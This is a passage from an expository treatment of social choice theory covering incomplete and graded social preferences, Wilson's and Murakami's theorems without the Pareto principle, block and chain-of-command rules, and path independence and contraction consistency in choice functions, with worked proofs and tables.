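Bossert and Suzumura also state the converse, that every collection of powers without such circles comes from some consistent rule. Condorcet's cycle is a counterexample. Suppose any two of three voters are decisive against the third on every pair, and no voter is decisive alone. The losing group always has one member, who can't defeat anyone, so these powers never run in a circle. Yet any rule that gives voters these powers produces Condorcet's cycle. Excluding cycles therefore requires considering whole profiles, not only chains of groups. Their parallel between consistency and acyclicity still holds, because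 leaving ties unranked doesn't change anyone's power to produce a strict preference.

### Requiring society to rank something

Society could be allowed to leave some options unranked but still be required to rank at least one pair of different options at every profile. In *Incomplete decision-making and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, Cato (2018) proves that no normatively desirable rule can satisfy this requirement.

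For transitive relations, Weymark's theorem explains the difficulty. If the oligarchy has two or more members, two of them can have exactly opposite rankings, and society then leaves every pair unranked. Only a one-person oligarchy, which is a dictatorship, can avoid this.

*Graph Aggregation* (2016) reports a related theorem that Pini and colleagues published in 2009. Arrow's theorem does not apply to incomplete preferences in general, but a version of it holds if every preference relation must have a top or a bottom option. A top option is at least as good as every other option, and every other option is at least as good as a bottom option. Two oligarchs with opposite rankings would violate this requirement, because society would have neither a top nor a bottom option.

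Another way to limit incompleteness is to strengthen the condition against vetoes. Blau and Deb's condition requires that, for each person, there is some case where the person prefers x to y but society does not find x at least as good as y. If the social relation is complete, society must then overrule the person by ranking y above x. An incomplete relation can instead meet the condition by leaving x and y unranked, as the strong Pareto rule does.

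Bossert and colleagues instead require a case where the person prefers x to y but society finds y at least as good as x. They prove that, with at least as many options as voters, no consistent rule can meet this requirement if it also satisfies pairwise independence, neutrality and monotonicity and sometimes produces a strict preference. Under these axioms, if everyone but one person prefers x to y, society must find x at least as good as y. In Condorcet's circular profile, society therefore finds each option at least as good as the next, and consistency makes all these comparisons ties. In another profile, a chain of such ties can link two options that society ranks strictly, which creates a cycle that consistency forbids.

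### Degrees of preference

Under the strong Pareto rule, a single dissenter can turn a strict social preference into no ranking. Duddy and Piggins describe a more gradual alternative, in which social preference has a degree between 0 and 1. Under their proportional rule, the degree to which society prefers x to y is roughly the share of people who do. A dissenter can keep the degree below 1 but can't reduce it to 0. If two of three people prefer x, for example, the degree is 2/3.

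Whether such weak vetoes are possible depends on how transitivity is defined for degrees of preference. Suppose society prefers x to y to degree a and y to z to degree b. One condition requires society to prefer x to z to a degree of at least the smaller of a and b. Another requires a degree of at least a + b − 1, or 0 if that number is negative. Duddy and Piggins prove that Arrow's other axioms lead to an oligarchy under either condition. Under the first condition, each oligarch can reduce an opposing social preference to degree 0. Under the second, a veto may do no more than keep that preference below degree 1.

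The proportional rule satisfies the condition with a + b − 1. If a fraction a of the voters prefers x to y and a fraction b prefers y to z, at least a fraction a + b − 1 must hold both preferences and so prefer x to z. In Condorcet's cycle, society prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each to degree 2/3. These degrees give more information about the voters than an unranked pair would, but they do not identify a best option. If society acts only on preferences above a fixed degree, the result is a special-majority rule, with the same limits on how many options it can handle without cycles.

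### Choosing among unranked options

Incompleteness avoids Arrow's theorem if society only needs to record the judgments on which its members agree, but it helps much less if society must choose an option. An acyclic relation on a finite set always leaves at least one option undominated, even if the relation is incomplete, so society can choose something. However, under the strong Pareto rule, the undominated options are the Pareto-optimal ones, and in a large society these may be almost all the options.

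Society could choose among unranked options by extending its relation to an ordering, which the extension theorem guarantees is possible at each profile. However, a method that selects an extension at every profile is itself a rule with complete and transitive social relations, so by Arrow's theorem it must have a dictator or violate pairwise independence. The Borda count, for example, respects all unanimous judgments but violates pairwise independence, because it decides the remaining pairs by also considering where people rank other options.

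Suzumura argues that partial rankings can play a more constructive role. Suppose one person ranks three options x, y, z from best to worst, and another ranks them y, z, x. They agree only that y is better than z. A policy-maker's own ordering is x, y, z. One partial ranking derived from it places both x and y above z, which excludes z. Another places x above y and y above z but leaves x and z unranked, which excludes y and z. Only x is not excluded by either, and x is also the best option in the full ordering. Suzumura proves that this method works generally when unanimity leaves at least two pairs unranked. Partial rankings can thus lead to the right choice, but only if the policy-maker already has a complete ordering to derive them from.

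Choosing arbitrarily among undominated options can also leave everyone worse off over time. In the library example, society may choose the pool over the better library because the two are unranked, and later choose the original library over the pool for the same reason. It has then exchanged the better library for one that everyone considers worse, as it could with ties. Society could prevent this by refusing anything worse than the better library it once could have had, but its later choices would then depend on its earlier ones as well as on the available options.

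## Wilson's theorem: rationality without the Pareto principle

Nearly every proof so far began with the Pareto principle. The economist Robert Wilson replaced it with non-imposition in *Social Choice Theory without the Pareto Principle* (1972). His version requires that, for any options x and y, there is at least one profile at which society finds x at least as good as y. This rules out a strict social preference that holds at every profile, but it allows two options to be tied at every profile.

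Wilson's theorem again assumes at least three options and finitely many individuals. Suppose a rule satisfies universal domain, pairwise independence and non-imposition, and its social relation is always complete and transitive. Then there is a dictator or an inverse dictator, or society is indifferent among all options at every profile. An inverse dictator is a person whose strict preference for x over y always makes society strictly prefer y to x.

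### How non-imposition leads back to Arrow

In *A note on social choice theory without the Pareto principle*, Malawski and Zhou (1994) derive Wilson's theorem from Arrow's. They show that under Wilson's axioms a rule must satisfy the Pareto principle, satisfy its reverse, or tie all options at every profile. Under the reverse principle, society prefers y to x whenever everyone prefers x to y.

Suppose first that, for some pair x and y, society prefers x to y whenever everyone does. Let z be a third option. By non-imposition, society finds y at least as good as z at some profile. If everyone keeps their ranking of y and z from that profile but puts x above both, society prefers x to y and, by independence, still finds y at least as good as z. By transitivity, it then prefers x to z. Since everyone prefers x to z in this case, independence implies that society prefers x to z whenever everyone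 does.

We can replace x in the same way. At some profile society finds z at least as good as x. We keep those comparisons and put y below both options in every ranking. Everyone then prefers z to y, and so does society, because it finds z at least as good as x and prefers x to y. Replacing one option at a time reaches every pair, which gives the Pareto principle. If society instead prefers y to x whenever everyone prefers x to y, the same steps with the social preferences reversed give the reverse principle.

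The remaining possibility is that a unanimous preference always produces a tie. Suppose society prefers x to y at some profile. Move a third option z to the bottom of every ranking, without changing how anyone compares x and y. Everyone now prefers both x and y to z, so society ties both with z. Transitivity then makes x and y tie, which is a contradiction. Society must therefore be indifferent among all options at every profile.

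If the rule satisfies the Pareto principle, it has a dictator by Arrow's theorem. If it satisfies the reverse principle, reversing society's ranking at every profile gives a new rule that satisfies all of Arrow's axioms. The new rule therefore has a dictator, who is an inverse dictator under the original rule. Tanaka (2003), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition*, finds the inverse dictator directly, by narrowing a group whose shared preferences society always reverses down to one person.

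Arrow's theorem also follows from Wilson's, because the Pareto principle implies non-imposition and rules out both an inverse dictator and universal indifference. Malawski and Zhou conclude that the Pareto principle is "virtually redundant" in Arrow's theorem. That seems right as long as no social preference is imposed, because the principle then only selects dictatorship from the three outcomes Wilson's theorem allows, while the concentration of power comes from transitivity and independence.

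Wilson's theorem implies that if a rule is pairwise independent, always produces an ordering, and treats all individuals alike (anonymity) and all options alike (neutrality), then it ties everything. Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton (2004) derive this result from Wilson's theorem in *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments*, though Bengt Hansson had proved it in 1969. If a neutral rule ever ranks x strictly above y, exchanging x and y in everyone's ranking gives a profile at which it ranks y above x. Neutrality therefore implies non-imposition, so Wilson's theorem applies. Anonymity excludes dictators and inverse dictators, which leaves only the rule that ties everything.

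### Murakami's earlier theorem

The Japanese economist Yasusuke Murakami had published nearly the same result in his 1968 book *Logic and Social Choice*. He assumed Arrow's original condition, strict non-imposition, which requires that for any two different options x and y, society strictly prefers x to y at some profile. Murakami proved that such a rule satisfies either the Pareto principle or its reverse, and has either a dictator or an inverse dictator.

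Holliday and Kelley (2020), in *A note on Murakami's theorems and incomplete social choice without the Pareto principle*, show that later authors were mistaken to call Wilson's theorem stronger than Murakami's on the ground that Wilson's condition allows permanent ties. Suppose society strictly prefers x to y at one profile and finds z at least as good as x at another. Some profile combines the individual comparisons of x and y from the first with those of z and x from the second, and there society strictly prefers z to y. Further replacements produce a strict preference in each direction on every pair. Wilson's condition therefore implies Murakami's whenever society has a strict preference at even one profile, so the only rule Wilson's theorem adds is the one that ties all alternatives at every profile.

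### Rules with a fixed order of blocks

Also dropping non-imposition allows some rules that concentrate power less. Suppose a charity's statutes rank two medical projects, a and b, above two cultural projects, c and d. An odd number of members, whose rankings contain no ties, vote by majority on how to order a and b, and separately on how to order c and d.

The charity's ranking is always transitive, since no vote involves more than two options. It is also pairwise independent, because the order of a and b depends only on how members compare those two, and the order of a and c never changes. With three or more members, nobody is a dictator. But if all members rank the projects c, d, a, b, the charity still ranks them a, b, c, d, which contradicts four unanimous preferences.

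*Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* (Mossel, 2009) explains why voting works on separate pairs but not on overlapping ones. Suppose that no ranking contains ties, that voter 1 can sometimes change society's preference between a and b by changing sides, and that voter 2 can sometimes do the same for b and c. Then some profile produces a cycle.

To find it, place a, b and c in a circle. A voter's comparison goes with the circle if it puts a above b, b above c or c above a, and against it otherwise. Three comparisons form a ranking unless they all go the same way. Now fix how everyone except voter 1 compares a and b so that voter 1 can change the result, and fix how everyone except voter 2 compares b and c so that voter 2 can change the result.

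Around the circle from a to b to c and back to a, let voter 1's preference between c and a run in the opposite direction to their preference between b and c. Let everyone else's preference between c and a run in the opposite direction to their preference between a and b. Voter 1 can then reverse their preference between a and b, and voter 2 can reverse theirs between b and c, without making their rankings cyclic or changing anyone's preference between c and a. By independence, society's preference between c and a stays the same. Whichever direction it runs, voters 1 and 2 can make society's other two preferences run the same way, so society's preferences form a cycle.

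A transitive rule must therefore let one person decide both pairs, unless one pair has a fixed result. In the charity, different people can influence the two votes because a fixed order separates the pairs.

Wilson's second theorem shows that every pairwise independent rule with social orderings has such a block structure. A fixed ranking places x at least as high as y if society finds x at least as good as y at some profile. This ranking is complete because society's relation is. It is also transitive. If society finds x at least as good as y at one profile and y at least as good as z at another, then it finds x at least as good as z at a profile that combines the individual preferences over x and y from the first with those over y and z from the second. Options on the same level of the fixed ranking form a block. Society's strict preference between options in different blocks is the same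 at every profile. Within a block, non-imposition holds, so any block of three or more options has a dictator or an inverse dictator, or society always ties all its options. A block of two can use any rule.

Different blocks can have different dictators. One set of three options might follow person 1's ranking, another person 2's, and a third the reverse of person 3's. For rankings without ties, Mossel shows that these are the only possible rules, with no permanent ties inside a block. If non-imposition also holds, there are exactly 2n rules for n voters, each of which copies or reverses one person's ranking.

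### Chains of command

When individuals can be indifferent, a dictator may leave some pairs of alternatives undecided. Neither Arrow nor Wilson described which rules can settle them. Mossel and Tamuz (2009), in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, show that the pairs a dictator or inverse dictator leaves undecided must pass to another rule of the same general kind, applied to the remaining people. That rule has its own fixed blocks and may have its own dictators, who in turn pass on the pairs they leave undecided.

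For example, suppose a company follows its chief executive's strict preferences among the options x, y, z and w. If she is indifferent between x and y, another executive decides, and if he is indifferent too, x comes first. If she is indifferent between z and w, the other employees vote. If she is indifferent between an option from the first pair and one from the second, the company can rank the one from the first pair higher. This rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. It satisfies the Pareto principle because any strict preference that everyone shares is also the chief executive's. An imposed order, which Arrow's theorem excludes at the top level, is therefore allowed when the chief executive is indifferent.

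However, the chief executive cannot let three different people decide the three pairs among x, y and z, because their preferences could combine into a cycle. Mossel and Tamuz also give formulas for counting the permitted rules. The following figures are for two people and three options, with ties allowed.

| Conditions that the rule satisfies | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| Pairwise independent and complete | 7,625,597,484,987 |
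| Also always transitive | 118,825 |
| Also non-imposed | 733 |
| Also satisfies the Pareto principle | 366 |

The 733 non-imposed rules consist of 366 with a dictator, 366 with an inverse dictator and one rule that ties all the options. More than 99 per cent of the 118,825 transitive rules keep one option permanently at the top or bottom and use some rule for the other two. Transitivity therefore allows two people many rules but few ways to share power over three options.

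We can describe a ranking of A, B and C without ties by answering three yes-or-no questions, namely whether A is above B, whether B is above C and whether C is above A. Every combination of answers is possible except three yeses or three noes. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (2025) extends Mossel's approach to groups that answer other sets of logically connected questions.

Bordes and colleagues extend Wilson's theorem to economic settings in which some preferences never occur. They apply it to sets of three options that people can rank in every possible way. If two such sets share a pair of options, the same person must be the dictator or inverse dictator for both, so the result extends through chains of overlapping sets.

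This does not apply to pairs on which someone's preference never varies. Suppose a community chooses quantities of public goods and everyone always prefers having some to having none. Society can follow one person's ranking of all the positive quantities and still always rank "none" first. That person is not a dictator over all pairs, because society overrides their preference for having some, which everyone else shares.

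Wilson also wrote about two subjects related to Arrow's framework. *The Game-Theoretic Structure of Arrow's General Possibility Theorem* (1972) treats decisive groups as the winning coalitions of a simple game, which specifies only which coalitions win. In these terms, a dictator is a player who wins alone and without whom no coalition wins. *The Finer Structure of Revealed Preference* (1970) belongs to revealed preference theory, which infers from choices the preferences that could explain them. It considers choices with less structure than a complete and transitive ordering would produce.

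### Reversed powers under weaker rationality

Reversing an ordering gives another ordering, so we can take any rule, reverse some people's rankings, and apply the rule to the result. The new rule produces the same social relations as the old one, though at different profiles, so it meets every requirement on those relations that the old one meets. Without the Pareto principle, every dictator, oligarch or vetoer in the earlier theorems therefore has a reversed counterpart. If several people share power, some may have ordinary powers and others reversed ones.

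Suppose society prefers x to y exactly when person 1 prefers x to y and person 2 prefers y to x, and is indifferent otherwise. Society's preference relation is then complete and quasi-transitive. When the two people agree, society is indifferent, so neither the Pareto principle nor its reverse holds. Person 1 has an ordinary veto. Person 2 has an inverse veto, since society never strictly prefers x to y when person 2 does.

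*Collective choice rules without the Pareto principle* (Fountain and Suzumura, 1982) studied quasi-transitive rules of this general type. For these rules, Wilson's non-imposition condition is too weak to ensure that a person's power over one pair extends to others. In an example from Holliday and Kelley, one person decides between a and b, while society ties every other pair. The social relation is still quasi-transitive because no two strict preferences can form a chain.

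Malawski and Zhou exclude that example by adding strict non-imposition, the condition that society has a strict preference on some pair at a profile where every individual also has a strict preference on that pair. Let S be the people who agree with society on that pair at that profile. The proof that spread the Pareto principle from pair to pair then works with strict preferences throughout. It shows that, on every pair, society agrees with S whenever everyone in S has one strict preference and everyone else has the opposite one.

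If we reverse the rankings of everyone outside S before applying the rule, we obtain a rule that satisfies the Pareto principle. By Gibbard's theorem, this new rule has an oligarchy. In the original rule, oligarchs inside S have ordinary vetoes and those outside S have inverse vetoes. If society's relation must also be a semiorder or an interval order, and there are at least four options, the oligarchy has only one member, as it does with the Pareto principle. That member is a dictator or an inverse dictator.

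Imposed preferences make this more complicated. *Quasitransitive Social Choice Without the Pareto Principle* (1981) divides the options into two sets. The first contains every option that at least one other option can never beat. The second contains the rest, and the Pareto principle holds among them. The paper then examines which groups can impose, reverse or block a social preference within and between the two sets. Since the principle may fail within the first set, the paper divides that set in the same way, and continues until a further division produces nothing new.

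Acyclicity allows even more variety, because power over one pair need not extend to another. Suppose persons 1 and 2 choose among x, y and z. For the pairs {x, y} and {x, z}, society has a strict preference only when both people share it. Between y and z, society prefers person 1's preferred option if person 2 has the opposite preference. All other comparisons are ties.

This rule satisfies strict non-imposition and cannot produce a cycle. If society prefers x to y and y to z, person 1 must rank them x, y, z, which prevents society from preferring z to x. If society prefers z to y and y to x, person 1 must rank them z, y, x, which prevents society from preferring x to z. Person 2 therefore has an ordinary veto on two pairs and an inverse veto on the third. Under quasi-transitivity, one person could not hold both kinds of veto. If society leaves the ties unranked, the relation is Suzumura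 consistent, so Suzumura consistency also allows one person to hold both.

Additional axioms can rule out reversed powers without the Pareto principle. Blau and Deb's theorem on acyclic rules, for example, yields an ordinary vetoer because its monotonicity condition stops society from turning against an option when people move towards it. Cato (2012), in *Social choice without the Pareto principle*, studies the problem systematically for Suzumura consistency, acyclicity and several conditions between acyclicity and transitivity. Following Murakami, he first looks for axioms that make a rule satisfy the Pareto principle or its reverse, and then derives impossibility theorems from them.

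### Unanimity without a social ranking

Holliday and Kelley show that if society's relation must be transitive but may be incomplete, every rule that meets universal domain, pairwise independence and strict non-imposition satisfies the Pareto principle, satisfies its reverse, or leaves x and y unranked whenever everyone prefers x to y. The rule that combines person 1's ranking with the reverse of person 2's is an example of the third kind if it leaves pairs unranked instead of tying them, so ordinary and reversed powers can coexist here too.

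A unanimous preference cannot produce a social tie under these axioms. Suppose everyone prefers x to y but society ranks them as tied. By strict non-imposition, society prefers y to some third option z at some profile. When those comparisons are combined with a unanimous preference for x over both y and z, society prefers x to z, as everyone does, and the usual replacement steps establish the Pareto principle. But the tie also makes y at least as good as x, and parallel steps establish the reverse principle, which no rule can satisfy together with the Pareto principle.

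Holliday and Kelley recover Murakami's conclusion by requiring society to rank at least one pair of different options at every profile. This excludes a rule that leaves every unanimous preference unranked, because such a rule ranks nothing when everyone has the same ranking without ties. If the rule satisfies the Pareto principle, the requirement reduces Weymark's oligarchy to a single dictator, as before. If the rule satisfies the reverse principle, applying the same argument to the reverse of society's relation yields an inverse dictator.

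They reach the same result from a condition that Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed to distinguish missing rankings from ties. If x and y are unranked, there must be a third option that is better or worse than one of them and unranked against the other. The library example satisfies this condition, because the better library is ranked above the original but remains unranked against the pool. The condition is plausible for a single relation but demanding when required at every profile, since society could then never leave everything unranked, even when its members disagree completely.

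### Turning cycles into ties

Weak independence lets a strict social preference between two options become a tie, but not reverse, while individual rankings of the pair stay the same. If social rankings must be complete and transitive, and there are at least four options, weak independence and the Pareto principle together still give someone a veto. *Social Choice without the Pareto Principle under Weak Independence*, by Coban and Sanver, shows that without the Pareto principle, anyone's having a veto is no longer necessary.

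When individual rankings have no ties, every weakly independent rule that produces social orderings can be built from a pairwise independent rule whose social relation is complete but may contain cycles. At each profile, the new rule replaces that relation with an ordering that keeps all its "at least as good as" judgments. Strict preferences may become ties but never reverse, so the new rule is weakly independent. Options that form a cycle in the original relation must all tie in the new ordering.

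If we start from majority voting and add only the necessary ties, we get a rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike. It ties A, B and C in Condorcet's profile. With four options, it can violate the Pareto principle, as the following profile shows.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | D | C | A |
| Second | A | D | B |
| Third | B | A | C |
| Worst | C | B | D |

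The rule ranks all four options as tied even though everyone prefers A to B, because majorities also prefer B to C, C to D and D to A. It still satisfies a weaker Pareto condition, because it never ranks an option strictly above one that everyone prefers to it.

With three options and an odd number of voters, the rule satisfies the full Pareto principle and gives nobody a veto. If everyone prefers A to B, anyone who prefers B to C also prefers A to C. So if a majority prefers B to C, a majority also prefers A to C, which means A and B cannot belong to the same cycle. The theorem that guarantees a vetoer therefore requires at least four options.

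This creates more social indifference, so Coban and Sanver are cautious about their positive result. The rule that ties everything also satisfies weak independence, so the important question is how far a rule can depart from universal indifference. For any given starting relation, tying only the options in each cycle adds the fewest ties. Coban and Sanver conjecture, but do not prove, that majority voting is the non-dictatorial starting rule that needs the fewest ties.

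## Choices without a ranking: path independence and contraction consistency

Every rule so far has given society a preference relation, even if an incomplete or intransitive one. Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, doubted that society should have one at all. He wrote that voting and the market rest on a philosophy of individualism "which presumes no social utility". DBx (2017), in *Quotation of the Day*, quotes the sentence to argue that democracy is meant to give each person a say, not to discover a will of the people. *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 book, adds that it is hard to see why group decisions should follow an ordering of their own unless society is some kind of organism.

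On this view, society needs only a choice function. If its choices from different sets of options don't have to be consistent with each other, Arrow's problem disappears. Society can, for instance, apply the Borda count separately to each set of available options. Kretz and Puppe (2025) give an example with seven voters in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*.

| | Two voters | Two voters | Three voters |
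|---|---|---|---|
| Best | x | z | y |
| Middle | y | x | z |
| Worst | z | y | x |

With 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places, y gets 15 points, z 14 and x 13, so society chooses y. If z is unavailable, x beats y by four votes to three. No fixed relation could produce both choices. If y were best of the three, it would be at least as good as x, and society would also have to choose it from {x, y}, possibly tied with x. Yet the rule satisfies universal domain, the Pareto principle and pairwise independence, since it is majority voting on pairs, and nobody has a veto.

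The missing requirement, which Gibbard calls "fixity", is that a single social preference relation determines every choice, whatever options are available. He argues that Arrow's own case for independence undermines it. Arrow held that preferences about unavailable options have no bearing on a choice. If so, the relevant information changes with the set of available options. While z is available, y is ahead because three voters place z between y and x. Once z is gone, that fact is irrelevant, and there is no obvious reason for the verdict on x and y to stay the same.

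### Why the order of decisions matters

Arrow replied in 1963 that "the paradox of social choice cannot be so easily exorcised". He wanted a social ordering so that the final choice would not depend on the path to it, and this reason applies to the Borda example too. The seven voters' pairwise votes form Condorcet's cycle, so if they decide in two stages, the agenda again determines the winner.

In 1973 Charles Plott turned Arrow's reason into a condition on choice functions. Suppose society splits the options into smaller sets, chooses from each, and then chooses among the options selected. Path independence requires the result to be the same however the options are split. Blair, Bordes, Kelly and Suzumura point out that a society with many options has to choose in stages because comparing them all at once takes too much effort. Path independence then removes any built-in bias towards the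 status quo and any reason to manipulate the agenda.

Path independence does not require a social ranking, so Plott hoped that it would achieve what Arrow wanted with a weaker requirement. He wrote that "the immediate impossibility result discovered by Arrow is avoided", but warned that the lines between his condition and the older ones were "very thinly drawn".

### Which conditions add up to a ranking

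Write C(S) for the set of options that society chooses from S. The following conditions connect choices from different sets.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Contraction consistency | If society chooses x from a set, it chooses x from every smaller set that contains x |
| Expansion consistency | If society chooses x from S and from T, it chooses x from S ∪ T |
| Strong expansion (Sen's beta) | If S is part of T and society chooses some member of C(S) from T, it chooses all of C(S) from T |
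| Superset property | If S is part of T, then C(T) is never a proper part of C(S) |
| Path independence | C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)) |

The base relation records choices from pairs. We write x R\* y if society chooses x from {x, y}, with or without y, and x P\* y if it chooses only x. Every choice function has a base relation, but the base relation need not explain choices from larger sets. It explains them only under certain combinations of conditions, assuming society can face any non-empty finite set.

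| Conditions satisfied | Relation whose best options society always chooses |
|---|---|
| Contraction consistency and strong expansion | Complete and transitive |
| Path independence and expansion consistency | Complete and quasi-transitive |
| Contraction and expansion consistency | Complete and acyclic |
| Path independence alone | Possibly none |
| Contraction consistency alone | Possibly none |

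Under contraction and expansion consistency, the alternatives society chooses from a set S are exactly those that are best in S according to the base relation. If society chooses x from S, then by contraction consistency it also chooses x from {x, y} for every y in S, so x is best in S. Conversely, if x is best in S, society chooses x from each of these pairs. The union of the pairs is S, so applying expansion consistency repeatedly shows that society chooses x from S.

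Contraction consistency by itself also keeps the base relation acyclic. In a cycle of strict preferences, each option loses a pairwise choice to the option before it. If society chose an option from the set of all those in the cycle, contraction consistency would require it to choose that option from the losing pair as well. Society therefore could not choose any of them, but a choice function must choose at least one. So no rule that decides pairs by majority voting can satisfy contraction consistency at Condorcet's profile, whatever it chooses from all three options.

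Suzumura and his co-authors prove that path independence is equivalent to contraction consistency plus the superset property. Suppose a choice function C is path independent. If we split a set T into S and the rest, every option society chooses from T must also be chosen from the part that contains it, which is contraction consistency. The superset property requires that when S is part of T, C(T) is never a proper part of C(S). Suppose it were. Choosing from S and T separately would leave C(S) ∪ C(T), which is just C(S). Society chooses all of C(S) from C(S), so path independence would make C(T) equal to C(S), a contradiction.

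In the other direction, if society chooses an option from S ∪ T, contraction consistency implies that it also chooses that option from S or from T, and again from the combined set of options chosen from S and T. The superset property then rules out any other choices from that combined set, so choosing in two stages gives the same result as choosing directly from S ∪ T.

Two relations from earlier show what the stronger conditions add. In the first, A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C. Society chooses only A from all three options but both A and C from {A, C}, which violates the superset property. The result also depends on the order of the contests. If society first eliminates B in a contest with A, it ends with a tie between A and C, but if it first eliminates C in a contest with B, only A remains. In the second relation, A ties with B, B ties with C, and C beats A. Path independence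 holds, but society chooses both A and B from {A, B} and only B and C from all three. This violates strong expansion, which requires society to choose A from all three if it chooses A from {A, B} and B from all three.

### Choices that no relation explains

Suppose society chooses only x from {x, y, z} but chooses everything from any smaller set. These choices satisfy contraction consistency, but no relation can generate them. Since society keeps both members of every pair, the relation would have to make all three options tie, and society would then choose all three from the full set. The superset property also fails.

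Such choices could come from a group of two that chooses every option at least one member would choose. Suppose member 1 prefers x to y and y to z but is indifferent between x and z, while member 2 prefers x to z and z to y but is indifferent between x and y. Each would pick only x from all three options, so the group does too. But the group keeps both options in every pair, because member 1 would accept either x or z, member 2 would accept either x or y, and they disagree about y and z.

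Path-independent choices can also be ones that no relation generates. In a two-voter example from Kretz and Puppe, one voter ranks the options a, b, c and the other c, b, a, and society chooses every option that is some voter's favourite. It chooses both options from every pair but only a and c from all three. The result is path independent because, when options are eliminated in stages, each voter's favourite survives every stage, and no other option can become a favourite while those remain.

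If there are finitely many options, contraction consistency guarantees a strict ranking whose top available option is always among society's choices. We can build this ranking by putting one of society's choices from the full set at the top, removing it, and repeating the process with the remaining options. For any set S, let x be its highest-ranked member. When x was added to the ranking, all of S was still available and society chose x, so by contraction consistency it also chooses x from S. The ranking need not determine what else society chooses, but someone who accepts contraction consistency has given up less of Arrow's framework than it may seem.

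### Path independence produces a vetoer

Blair, Bordes, Kelly and Suzumura combined their overlapping results in 1976 to test Plott's hope. They assumed at least three options and a finite group of at least three voters. They proved that if a rule satisfies universal domain, the Pareto principle and pairwise independence, and its choice function is path independent at every profile, then some voter is a vetoer. The Pareto principle here applies only to pairs, and requires that if everyone prefers x to y, society chooses only x from {x, y}. Whenever a vetoer prefers x to y, society's choice from {x, y} includes x.

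Path independence makes the base relation quasi-transitive. Suppose x P\* y and y P\* z. If society first considers y and z, it chooses y, and then chooses x over y. If it first considers x and y, it chooses x, and then must choose from {x, z}. The two paths must lead to the same result, so society chooses only x from {x, z}.

The base relation is also complete, so the proof of Gibbard's oligarchy theorem applies to it, with choices from pairs in place of social preferences, and shows that some voter has a veto. This also holds for two voters. With three or more, adding positive responsiveness again implies that there is a dictator.

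This proof uses only choices from pairs, so the theorem needs only a quasi-transitive base relation. Under path independence, the veto also has some effect on choices from larger sets. Suppose society chooses only y from a set that contains an option x which a vetoer prefers to y. By contraction consistency, society chooses y from {x, y}, and because of the veto it chooses x as well. The choice from the larger set is then a proper part of the choice from the pair, which the superset property forbids. Society can therefore choose a single option only if no vetoer prefers another available option to it. If the rule is anonymous, everyone is a vetoer, and a sole winner must be at the top of everyone's ranking. This bears out the complaint of Suzumura and his co-authors that the known path-independent rules with no quasi-transitive relation behind them were not very selective.

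Kretz and Puppe find a similar pattern when individuals, too, have path-independent choice functions instead of rankings. They require that if all individuals have the same choice function, society adopts it. They also require that whether society chooses x from a set depends only on who would choose x from that set, and that more support never hurts x. The only rules that meet these conditions are oligarchies in which society chooses every option that at least one member of the oligarchy would choose.

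### Contraction consistency and responsiveness

With contraction consistency alone, society can avoid vetoers if there are more voters than options. If there are m options in all, society can choose from any set every option that at least 1/m of the voters rank first in that set. Some option always qualifies because no set has more than m options. The rule satisfies contraction consistency because removing options never reduces the number of voters who rank a remaining option first. It belongs to a family of quota rules that Kretz and Puppe describe. On pairs, it is the special-majority rule from the discussion of acyclic relations, with the same high threshold.

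Such rules violate positive responsiveness, and this is unavoidable. Suzumura and his co-authors show that, with at least four voters, contraction consistency, the Pareto principle, pairwise independence and positive responsiveness together imply that someone is a vetoer. Because contraction consistency makes the base relation acyclic, Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein's theorem about acyclic relations gives the same conclusion. Instead of acyclicity, the 1976 proof uses the weaker condition that the base relation has no strict cycle of three options.

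In outline, the proof first finds a person who can secure at least a tie on some pair against everyone else. Suppose there is no such person, so that a lone dissenter always loses. Say that a group wins for x over y if society chooses only x from {x, y} whenever every member prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Let V be a smallest group that wins on some pair, say for x over y. V has at least two members, including persons 1 and 2. Consider three profiles, F, G and H.

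| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Rest of V | Everyone outside V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | x, y, z | z, x, y | z, x, y | y, z, x |
| G | all three tied | z, y, x | x, z, y | y, x, z |
| H | x, y, z | z, x, y | nobody | y, z, x |

In F, x beats y because V wins, and z beats x because only person 1 dissents. To avoid a cycle, z must at least tie with y.

In G, person 1 no longer prefers y to z, so by positive responsiveness z now beats y. V without person 2 is too small to make x beat y, so y would at least tie with x even if person 1 preferred x. Person 1 is instead indifferent between them, which breaks any tie in y's favour, so y beats x. Since z beats y and y beats x, z must at least tie with x to avoid a cycle. If person 1 then comes to prefer z to x, z beats x with only persons 1 and 2 in favour. V is a smallest winning group, so it has just these two members.

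In H, x therefore beats y. Since person 2 is the lone dissenter on y and z, y beats z, so x must at least tie with z. But only person 1 prefers x to z, so z should have beaten x. This contradiction shows that some person can hold out alone on some pair.

Extending this power to other pairs is harder than under quasi-transitivity, because ruling out cycles yields only ties. Another voter must change position to turn each tie into a win before the next step. For instance, suppose person 1 can secure a tie for x against y alone. Let person 1 rank the options x, y, t, let person 2 tie x and y above t, and let everyone else rank them y, t, x. Since person 2 is indifferent between x and y instead of preferring y, x now beats y. Everyone prefers y to t, so y beats t, and x must at least tie with t. But this result still relies on person 2, who also prefers x to t. The proof removes the need for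 help by using four more profiles in which persons 2, 3 and 4 change their rankings. The theorem fails with only three voters, where the rule that gives the status quo an extra vote is a counterexample.

Other theorems about complete, acyclic relations carry over in the same way because they apply to the base relation. For example, Duggan's 2016 theorem implies that a vetoer exists even if breaking a tie takes about a third of the voters. Suzumura and his co-authors conclude that the existence of a social ranking "is not the culprit" in the impossibility theorems.

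Their results support this for pairs. But under contraction consistency alone, vetoes over pairs may not limit choices from longer lists. Suppose society chooses the Borda winner from the full list of three or more options, and from any shorter list chooses every option except those that voters unanimously rank below another option on that list. A Borda winner is never unanimously ranked below another option, so contraction consistency holds. Every voter has a veto over pairs, but no voter can use it to stop society from choosing a single winner from the full list. If society always chooses from that list, the vetoes have no effect. Path independence excludes this rule because it implies that a voter with a veto over pairs can also prevent a sole winner from the full list.

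### Extending May's theorem

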